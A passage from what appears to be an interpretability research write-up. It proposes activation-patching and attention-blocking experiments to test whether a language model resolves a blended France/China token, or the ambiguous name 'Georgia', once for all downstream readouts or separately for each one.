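| After the choice, writing in only the part of China that predicts the capital | All readouts switch. | At most the capital switches. | Only the capital switches. |

The small push is a cleaner test than an ordinary strength sweep, in which the capital and currency lookups may switch at different strengths only because one is more sensitive. If the push comes before a shared choice, the network turns a slight advantage for China into a full representation of China, which both lookups receive. They should therefore switch at the same strength, even if their sensitivities differ. After the choice, the same push should do nothing, because the activation is already well inside the region for France.

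For the late patch, the experimenter would use a separate set of trials to find the part of the activation that predicts whether the model answers "Paris" or "Beijing". If setting that part to its value for China also changes the currency and the tool call, the three readouts probably use the same result. This works only if the readouts sometimes disagree. If they always agree, the part that predicts the capital will also contain whatever predicts the currency, and the experimenter has to cut the path to one readout instead.

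A question's tokens can attend to the mixed token in early layers, where it is still a blend of France and China, so each branch could resolve the ambiguity separately even if the mixed token later settles on one country. To test this, the experimenter can block this attention in the layers before the mixed token settles. If the readouts then agree more often, some branches had been using the early blend to resolve the ambiguity separately.

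No ordinary word produces a mixed embedding, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a naturally ambiguous name. "Georgia" can mean a country whose capital is Tbilisi or an American state whose capital is Atlanta. The experimenter could add or remove clues in the surrounding text to bring the model close to the threshold between the two meanings, then check whether a model that answers "Tbilisi" also gives the currency as the lari and requests the weather for the country.
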